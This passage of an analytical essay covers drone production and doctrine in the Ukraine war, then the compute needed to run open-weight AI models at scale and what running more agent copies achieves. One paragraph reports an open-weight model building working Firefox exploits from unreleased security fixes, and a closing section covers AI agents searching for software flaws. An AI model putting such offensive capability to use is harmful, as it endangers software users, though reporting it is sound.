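Drones also need pilots. If a crew can launch ten drones a day, Ukraine would need about 2,700 crews on duty to use 10 million a year, and over 5,000 to use 20 million. Ukraine's armed forces had no formal drone operator job when the war began. They have since created several, along with a separate branch for drones, and the Irregular Warfare Center describes efforts to make drone flying part of basic training.

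Russia has done much the same. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* reports that Russia has opened a separate military school for drone officers and bought 18,000 drones for 450 ordinary schools. It has also set up an elite drone unit, Rubicon, which hunts Ukrainian pilots and trains other Russian units. Ukraine's lead in organization was therefore temporary, like Prussia's after 1870.

### Small workshops and large manufacturers

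Molloy counts seven Ukrainian drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025. The Irregular Warfare Center reports at least 500 in 2026, so large companies have not absorbed all the small ones. But a few companies could still make most of the drones. If 500 companies split production of 9 million FPVs a year equally, each would make about 50 a day. A factory that makes 1,000 a day would have 4% of the market, and twenty of them would have 80%.

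Ukraine's way of buying drones helps small manufacturers. Brigades have had their own money for drones since 2024, and they can order the models they want through an online system, DOT-Chain Defence. The state procurement agency handles the contract and payment. Units also earn points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for more equipment. A workshop can therefore sell a few hundred drones to one brigade, hear within days what went wrong and change the design.

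Other parts of the system favour larger companies. РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026) reports that the agency also buys by specification, stating what a drone must do without naming a model. A small company can compete for these contracts only if it can deliver the whole quantity. The defence ministry says that more predictable contracts let manufacturers plan ahead and order parts, which helps those that can buy 100,000 motors at once.

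Molloy finds that the industry has begun to standardize its designs, because many different models of drone are hard to repair and supply. Standard parts could help small companies survive as suppliers or assemblers, even if fewer of them design their own drones. Production of long-range drones is already more concentrated, because they need engines, larger airframes and test sites.

Russia relies more than Ukraine on large factories and state orders. This makes it easier to produce one design in bulk, but new designs can take longer. UNITED24 Media estimates that Russia needed about two and a half years to take jet drones from experiments to mass production.

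### Gilli and Gilli's prediction

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that cheap drones would not give poor countries and terrorist groups the kind of air power that only the United States had, contrary to what many analysts expected at the time. They argued that building advanced drones requires laboratories, test sites and experience that companies in other industries do not have, and that armies need a lot of organization and infrastructure to use them. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions.

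*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) describes the organizational problem in more detail. A single Reaper, the large American attack drone, needed 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. Armies also needed satellites to control drones over long distances, and other weapons to attack the targets the drones found. Gilli and Gilli concluded that the drone revolution was unlikely to redistribute military power.

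This was a poor forecast of what happened in Ukraine. A crew of two or three people can fly an FPV drone, and the drone itself destroys the target. Commercial satellites and mobile networks provide much of the communication that Gilli and Gilli thought few countries could afford. They had also argued in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) that mortars and car bombs were more cost-effective for armed groups, and that simple countermeasures such as rifle fire made drones too vulnerable to matter much. But at $500 each, drones can be cost-effective even for an army that expects to lose four out of five.

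Their prediction can be only partly defended on the grounds that it was about large, reusable drones, because it also covered loitering munitions, which are close relatives of the FPV and the Shahed. They wrongly assumed that a useful loitering munition would have to be advanced. They also wrote that Turkey had failed to make its own version of the Predator, an older American drone, but Turkey went on to export its Bayraktar TB2 to dozens of countries. Molloy writes that three countries had armed drones in 2010, over 40 did by 2024 and 118 do now, although the large jump after 2024 suggests that the last figure is based on a broader definition.

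Gilli and Gilli were right about large drones. Ukraine's Bayraktars, which cost about $5 million each, destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the war but were much less useful once Russia had organized its air defences. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, explain this as part of an old contest between aircraft trying to hide and defenders trying to find them. In their view, drones had not removed the advantages of stronger and more skilled armed forces.

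They were also right that organization matters. Ukraine's new branch, training courses, procurement system and constant redesign are complements of the kind they described. But they overestimated how long these would take to develop. Ukraine took about three years, during an invasion, although it had advantages that many countries lack, including engineers from the old Soviet aerospace industry and a large software sector.

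### Horowitz's "precise mass"

For decades armies had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that this choice is disappearing. They call the use of unmanned weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to deploy in large numbers "precise mass". Ukraine is one of their main examples, because it could make four million drones a year even though its economy ranked only 57th in the world.

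Horowitz had been more cautious about drones in 2016. Gilli and Gilli cited a forthcoming article by Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann in support of their own prediction. Drones have changed a great deal since then, as the consumer electronics industry has produced better cameras, batteries and software.

The production figures fit the idea of precise mass much better than the prediction of slow diffusion, but precise mass mainly describes a fall in the cost of entry. Once both sides can make accurate drones by the million, the side that can make more may regain the advantage.

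Attacks on cities show how this could happen. Suppose a country's air defences can stop 200 drones in one night. If the enemy sends 250, 50 get through, but if it doubles the attack to 500, 300 get through, six times as many. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's order of over 100,000 drones as an attempt to exhaust air defences in this way. Cheap interceptors let the smaller side stop more drones, but only if it can make and crew enough of them.

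Each extra drone seems to bring a smaller gain at the front. РБК-Україна reports that Russian troops used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, until the number of first-person-view (FPV) drones forced them to change. They now often advance in twos and threes, so each drone has fewer men to hit. Ukraine also has to spread its troops out, because Russia has plenty of FPVs too.

More recent assessments differ on how long the change will last. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine. Molloy calls the change a structural shift that will outlast the war. Both draw heavily on Ukrainian experience, and Zagorodnyuk is a former Ukrainian defence minister. Fried is less sure that flying drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are improving quickly. The fall in interception rates against jet-powered Gerans suggests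 that attackers can still adapt faster than defenders, at least for a while.

### How Ukraine held off a larger state

Artillery, portable anti-tank missiles, poor Russian planning and the determination of Ukrainian soldiers and civilians did more than drones to help Ukraine survive the first months of the war. Ukraine had very few drones when it stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv in March 2022.

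Drones became much more important as the war turned into one of attrition. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that they let Ukraine fight without matching Russia's troop numbers, though they do not replace soldiers. Drones also helped make up for Ukraine's shortage of shells when American military aid stalled for months in early 2024.

Foreign money explains a large part of Ukraine's ability to keep fighting. At λ = 1, Ukraine would have about an 8% chance of winning based on the size of the two economies, but Russia has not committed its whole economy to the war. Based on military spending in 2024, which was about $150 billion for Russia and $65 billion for Ukraine, Ukraine's chance would be 30%. Adding roughly $50 billion in foreign military aid to Ukraine's side would raise it to about 43%. Ukraine's own military spending also depended on foreign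 money, because foreign loans and grants paid for pensions, schools and hospitals while Ukrainian taxes went to the army.

By these figures, the two sides were much closer in resources than they look on a map, and they have made roughly similar numbers of drones. The war is therefore only weak evidence that scale does not matter in drone warfare.

Foreign supporters have also shifted from sending weapons to paying for Ukrainian ones. The EU paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026, and Powers reports that another €15.4 billion in EU defence support available by the end of the year was still unused. Ukraine has signed drone agreements with 11 countries. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deep-Strike Drones to Be Manufactured in the UK* (2026) reports that Ukraine and Britain will jointly produce Ukrainian middle-strike and long-range drones under one of these agreements, in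 British factories that are much harder for Russia to attack.

Because Ukraine makes its own weapons, it has more freedom than a country that has to buy them. In the autumn of 2026, the United States asked it to concentrate on defending the front and on middle-strike attacks instead of hitting targets deep inside Russia. *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine went ahead with plans to triple its long-range attacks, with support from its European partners.

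## The computers needed to run a freely available AI model at scale

Both armies in Ukraine can copy a drone design, but every drone still needs motors, a battery and a pilot. An open-weight AI model is even easier to copy, because it is only a computer file. The main expense is inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. If everyone has the same model, whoever can run the most copies may gain the advantage.

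### Sutskever and Bostrom on hardware

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of this claim in a January 2016 email to Elon Musk and other founders. OpenAI published the email in 2024 (main passage quoted in Willison, 2024). Sutskever worried that if OpenAI shared all its research, "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" could use it to build an unsafe AI, which might then improve extremely quickly. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, though until then sharing helped with recruitment.

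Sutskever was writing about the hardware needed to build an AI. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to build it, so the claim about running copies needs separate evidence.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if all developers share their algorithms, the main remaining differences between them are computing power and data. Because computing power can be bought, and governments can control it to some extent, he expected openness to give more influence to those who were already rich and powerful. He did not think this would necessarily put one group in charge, because computing power was fairly widely distributed. He thought a single company was more likely to make a crucial discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computers.

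Bostrom also thought that openness could help small groups. If every laboratory has to make all the discoveries itself, doubling a laboratory's size might more than double its chance of being first. It might only double that chance if all laboratories build on the same published work and only one idea is missing. Openness would then reduce economies of scale in research while making hardware more important. Bostrom concluded that the overall effect depended on whether ideas or hardware were in shorter supply.

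### The case that open weights spread power

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own. They also expect open weights to increase competition between developers, and think relying on a few closed models would let a few providers control critical technology. They accept that nobody can recall a model after its release.

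Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia and AMD make AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out. Bostrom had pointed out that a company can gain by giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which suggests they do not think free weights are enough.

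In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a few private laboratories deciding who can do advanced AI research. He wants universities, companies and governments to set up a shared research organization with its own large computers. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the others overlook.

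All of this is consistent with the claim about hardware. The letter and Konwinski compare a world with open models to one without them, while the claim about hardware is about the difference between two users of the same open model. Releasing the weights can greatly lower the cost of entry and still leave one user able to run a thousand times as many copies as another.

A single copy of a model can also be dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It identified the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

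### What Kimi K3 needs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the successor's weights in early November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with more training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well agents, here meaning running copies of a model that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, work through a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on it, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

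Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The chipmaker AMD (2026) lists the file size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But to run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing.

The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Most of its parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and each token goes to 16 of them. This saves a lot of calculation but little memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

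vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a popular program for running models, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which the model barely fits. With the slightly older B200, it needs at least 16. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more, but Spheron ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on a single eight-GPU server.

Kimi K3's licence puts few limits on large users. Moonshot AI requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Organizations that use the model internally are exempt, so a government could run a million copies for its own purposes without paying Moonshot.

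People who do not want to run a server can pay a hosting company by the token. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page lists $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. Text it has recently read costs $0.30 per million tokens to read again. Doubleword, another host, charges half as much for reading and writing if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

### One server and a 100-megawatt data centre

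Suppose a small organization has one server with eight GPUs, and a large one has a 100-megawatt data centre. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the data centre can power 50,000 GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave uses at least eight GPUs for each copy of Kimi K3. At eight GPUs per copy, the small organization can run one copy and the large one can run 6,250.

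One copy of the model can serve many users at once. CoreWeave tested it on 16 GPUs with up to 32 users, using agents with long tasks. OpenZeka sent 64 short requests at a time to a single eight-GPU server, which produced about 1,800 tokens a second in total, or about 28 a second for each request.

| | One server | 100 MW data centre |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 50,000 |
| Copies of Kimi K3 | 1 | 6,250 |
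| Agents on long tasks | 16 | 100,000 |
| Short requests at once | 64 | 400,000 |
| Yearly rent at $3 per GPU-hour | $210,000 | $1.3 billion |

*A worked example that assumes 2 kilowatts per GPU, 16 agents or 64 short requests per copy, and continuous use.*

The figures for agents are rough. Long tasks take up memory, and by AMD's estimates an eight-GPU server could hold only about six conversations of the maximum length, a million tokens each. Older chips do worse. When the cloud company Lambda ran 32 long requests on 16 B200 GPUs, each received only about nine tokens a second. A data centre full of B200s would hold half as many copies.

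The ratio of 6,250 to 1 is more reliable because, if both sides use the same kind of GPU, it depends only on how many each has. The large organization would not necessarily get 6,250 times as much done, since that depends on how useful the extra agents are.

### How much cheaper it is to run more copies

The large organization in this example pays 6,250 times the rent for 6,250 times as many GPUs, so it gets no economies of scale. Real prices do reflect some, but most of those savings come from keeping a single server busy.

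A GPU can serve several users almost as easily as one, because it can load a set of weights from memory once and use them for everyone. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) reports that a GPU handles 6,083 tokens a second in total when each user gets 50. The total is so large because it includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, this costs about $0.14 per million tokens.

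If 95% of an agent's tokens are text it is rereading, 4% are new text and 1% are its own writing, a million tokens would cost about $0.56 at OpenRouter's prices. That is four times as much as on a fully used server, so an organization would save money by renting its own server only if it could keep the server busy more than a quarter of the time. This result depends heavily on the mix of tokens, which may differ from the one SemiAnalysis tested.

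The savings beyond the first server are smaller. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026), a 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs 20% less per token than B300 servers. The largest cloud companies also pay about a quarter less for each GPU than an ordinary customer. Together these advantages would give the data centre about 1.7 times as much work per dollar as the single server, which is far smaller than the difference in their budgets.

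Access to new chips matters much more. At the same speed per user, the GB300 handles 8,047 tokens a second, compared with 1,622 for AMD's MI355X. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, the GB300 has 43 to 112 times the output of Nvidia's older H200, depending on the speed. The lower figure may be closer to the truth only at high speeds, and the H200's result is 70 tokens a second at every speed, so it may come from a single test. Even so, an organization that can get only old chips may need many times more of them to run the same model.

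### Who owns the computers

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. These figures show where the chips are, which is not always where their users are. A company in Brazil can rent a server in Texas, and American companies own data centres in other countries.

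Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, own a large share of this computing power. Chip supply is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's production data, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

The companies with the best models do not use most of the world's AI computing power. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that much of it probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, and systems that recommend products or posts. But this may change, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, faster than the world's total, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

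The largest data centres have about ten times the power of the 100-megawatt one in the example. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for the computers alone. A small country could perhaps afford a 100-megawatt data centre, but $35 billion is more than most countries spend on their armed forces in a year.

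Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power measured in calculations per second grew only 2.6-fold. The two differ because newer chips have improved more at running agents than in calculation speed. Counting chips or calculations therefore understates the advantage of owners who bought recently.

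This growth should continue for some time. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced in two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Ten million agents would fill 100 of the data centres in the example. The estimate is for the whole world, so it does not show whether ownership will become more or less concentrated.

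### Who makes, hosts and uses open models

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. OpenRouter lets customers choose between many models and passes their requests to different hosts. Its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or another company's service directly, so they are weak evidence about AI use as a whole.

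Developers can earn money from a model after giving away the weights. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, reports that Moonshot sells subscriptions and access by the token. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that releasing the weights allowed Moonshot to reach more users through other companies' computers. Those companies can earn money from hosting the model, while Moonshot gains influence and can charge the larger hosts for a licence.

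Mozilla also surveyed developers about the difficulties of using open models. The most common complaint, from 27% of 1,411 respondents, was the cost of computing or other infrastructure, followed by security and privacy at 26%. Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned cost about as often as those who continued, but were more likely to mention practical problems with running the models, so cost does not explain why they stopped.

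Mozilla found that larger companies were better than small ones at turning closed models into working products, but it found no such difference for open models. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has a reason to blame poor tools, which it could help fix. Still, this result counts against the idea that large organizations always get more from open weights. It covers only whether companies manage to use a model at all, not how much they can do with it.

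Many tasks do not need a model as large as Kimi K3. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. Mozilla reports that the best model that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leading closed model on a broad index of AI ability, while the best open model of any size was three points behind. Epoch AI estimated in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that models able to run on a home computer's GPU were a year or less behind the best models.

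Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on a million real questions in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), and found that they could accurately answer 88.7% of questions that needed only a single reply. This is good news for individuals who want an AI that nobody can take away, but answering a question is much easier than working for hours as an agent. The study also found that data-centre chips gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as personal computers running the same models, so large operators use electricity somewhat more efficiently even when the model fits on a laptop.

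### Chip supply and export controls

Li and Bye base their estimate on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each GPU, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Sevilla (2026) concludes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, based on trends in the number of tokens people use. In a shortage, the buyers with the most money or the longest contracts are likely to get the chips.

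Governments can also decide who gets this hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chan told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about the resulting shortage "all the time". Despite the shortage, Moonshot built a model close to the best American ones, but it then lacked the hardware to run enough copies to serve its customers.

Some chips still reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $50,000 per GPU, that would be 60,000 GPUs, more than enough to fill the data centre in the example. Smuggling on this scale could equip a large project, but it is far too small to close a gap of seven to one. Stewart also cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions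 in the chip supply chain.

### Losing access to rented computers

Most organizations that run open models at scale will probably rent computers, which gives the computers' owners and their governments some power over these customers. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Like the Ottoman navy in 1914, a customer may lose access just when a conflict makes it most valuable.

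Open weights make it easier to switch providers. A customer who loses access to a closed model has to find a different model and adapt to it, while a customer who runs Kimi K3 can keep a copy of the weights and send it to another host in about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But the new host must have suitable GPUs free, and most of the world's supply is in the United States. If the US government told all American cloud companies to refuse a customer, the rest of the world might not have enough spare capacity for a large project.

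Countries that own their computers are safer from a sudden cut-off. GPUs keep working for years, whereas an army that gets no new shells may run out of them in weeks. An embargo on chips would mainly stop a country from keeping up with others. If a country had 1% of the world's capacity to run AI agents in mid-2025 and then bought no more chips, its share would have fallen to about 0.2% by mid-2026.

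## What running more copies of an AI model achieves

An organization with a 100-megawatt data centre could run 6,250 times as many copies of Kimi K3 as one with a single server. It could use that computing power to work longer on one problem, attempt it many times, or work on many separate problems at once. Only working on separate problems is likely to produce results in proportion to the number of copies.

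### Why tenfold computing power rarely gives tenfold results

Suppose an agent solves 40% of a set of hard tasks using a million tokens per task, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 percentage points. It then solves 60% with ten million tokens per task and 80% with a hundred million.

Repeated attempts have a similar limit when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose there are five problems, and a single attempt has a 10% chance of solving the easiest, a 1% chance of solving the next, and so on down to 0.001% for the hardest. Ten attempts at each problem solve 0.8 problems on average, a hundred solve 1.7 and a thousand solve 2.7. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore solves about one more problem.

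If there are enough separate tasks for each agent to have its own, ten times as many agents finish ten times as many tasks.

| Computing power | Chance of solving one task by working longer | Problems solved out of five by repeated attempts | Separate tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.8 | 400 |
| 10× | 60% | 1.7 | 4,000 |
| 100× | 80% | 2.7 | 40,000 |

*A worked example. The last column starts with 1,000 tasks and assumes that agents solve 40% of them.*

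A small gain can still be worth a lot. Breaking one important code might matter more to a government than translating 40,000 documents.

### Longer work on one problem

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests agents on software security puzzles. It found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for about 8% of the puzzles, agents succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

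Returns look better when AISI measures task length instead of success rate. It estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when they could use 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Twenty times the computing power therefore let them complete tasks seven times as long. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so having more computers may become a bigger advantage as models improve.

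Some tasks hardly benefit from extra computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than usual on five tests. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 percentage points, although they used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The medical test HealthBench also showed a gain of only 0.3 points, even with over 600 times the usual budget. Most failed runs on these three tests ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

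AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. An agent can also waste tokens on a poor initial strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other AI models. On school mathematics, the agents made about 90% of their progress in the first half of their budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, they kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one.

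### Many attempts at the same problem

Starting again can help an agent that is stuck. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten short runs as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% |
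| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |

*Average success of six models with the same total number of tokens, from McFadyen and colleagues.*

The short runs did better on average, but three of the newer models did worse with them on FrontierMath. The comparison also assumes that someone can pick the right answer. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but there is no quick way to find out which of ten war plans is best.

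*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two users of the same model compete, each side's chance of having the best result equals its share of the total attempts. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. A thousand attempts against a hundred give the same 91%. This is the contest formula with λ = 1. However, the winning result may be only slightly better than the loser's.

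Liu and colleagues then gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 problems that have no known best solution. Several agents at first improved faster than they would have by starting afresh each time, but all eventually improved more slowly. This may be because an agent commits to an approach early and has more difficulty abandoning it as the work goes on. On a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones. Their ratings imply that the three sessions would beat the single one about 82% of the time and the ten about 89%. Strong human contestants, by contrast, improved faster as programming contests went on, and in one contest the top ten overtook the agents within days.

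### When extra agents get in each other's way

Agents can also work on one problem as a team. A team of Claude agents did 90% better than a single agent on one of Anthropic's own research tests, but Epoch AI points out that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens. The extra tokens may explain much of the gain.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents given the same total computing power, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a lead agent did 81% better than a single agent. On a game that required planning a series of steps, every type of team did between 39% and 70% worse. The teams had to use some of their tokens on messages, which left fewer for the task. Adding agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already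 succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Larger teams can make these problems worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team quadrupled token use. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, fell by 27% on logic tasks as the team grew from one agent to eight.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their version of the code the same name. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, then by a standard statistical formula, averaging the answers of ten copies gives as much information as 3.6 independent copies would, and averaging a thousand gives only as much as 5.

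*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the benefit of adding another identical agent quickly fell towards zero when agents voted on answers, and that a mixture of different agents worked better. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. It predicts that in some cases this number has a fixed ceiling, however many agents join.

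Newer models seem to work better in teams. When Anthropic increased its game-building teams from 10 agents to 80, the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, combined a much smaller share of their changes into the finished game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, but mainly because their agents avoided working in each other's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and combined most of their work. Better teamwork did not make up for poor design, and all the games were bad.

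### The Navier–Stokes problem and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest published examples of agents working together come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the effort used about 130 billion output tokens.

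OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work. A single server running 16 agents would take about six years to do that much work. The data centre from the previous section could run ten times as many agents at once as the 10,000 used here. A large organization could therefore finish such a project years earlier, if the project needed that many agents.

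OpenAI did not report how a smaller group of agents would have done with the same model. About 100 of its agents had already solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, replaced their model with an improved version partway through, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Any of these steps might have helped more than the number of agents. OpenAI also moved agents to Navier–Stokes because that problem looked the most promising of those it was trying, so the result is a poor guide to what 10,000 agents would do on a typical hard problem.

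OpenAI also had outside information, as it started after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. Just knowing that a solution exists can save a lot of searching. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been using. OpenAI denies having seen their work, although its final proof followed a similar method.

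Rewriting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of task, because many agents could work on separate parts at the same time. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and Anthropic wanted its agents to rewrite a simplified version in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof divided into 29,500 smaller theorems, and dozens of agents finished the work in 11 days with about 6 billion output tokens.

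Even so, Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of linked mathematical statements. They could use it to see which theorems still needed a proof.

Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original team. They needed a third as many tokens, so they produced tokens about three times as fast. The saving in tokens probably came mostly from a newer model and from 47 theorems that Anthropic supplied from the first project. Having more agents can explain at most the remaining threefold speedup, even though the team was probably at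 least ten times as large.

The second project was also fairly cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 2 billion would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text the agents read. A small university could afford that, and using fewer agents would mainly make the project take longer.

### Finding and repairing flaws in software

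Searching for security flaws is easy to divide, because agents can look at different programs or different parts of one program. In an Anthropic test, 45 agents running Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings in a shared forum. The team found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the team's flaws were outside the main code that the separate agents were assigned to search. Within the main code, both methods needed a similar number of tokens for each flaw.

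After an AI agent reports a software flaw, somebody has to check the report, judge how serious the flaw is, and write, test and release a repair. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI can produce these reports faster than software maintainers can deal with them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 reports, of which a tenth describe real flaws. If each report takes two hours to check and each real flaw takes 20 hours to repair, the total is 4,000 hours of work. Ten engineers could finish it in ten weeks. Ten times as many agents might produce 10,000 reports in the same time, but the same engineers would need almost two years.

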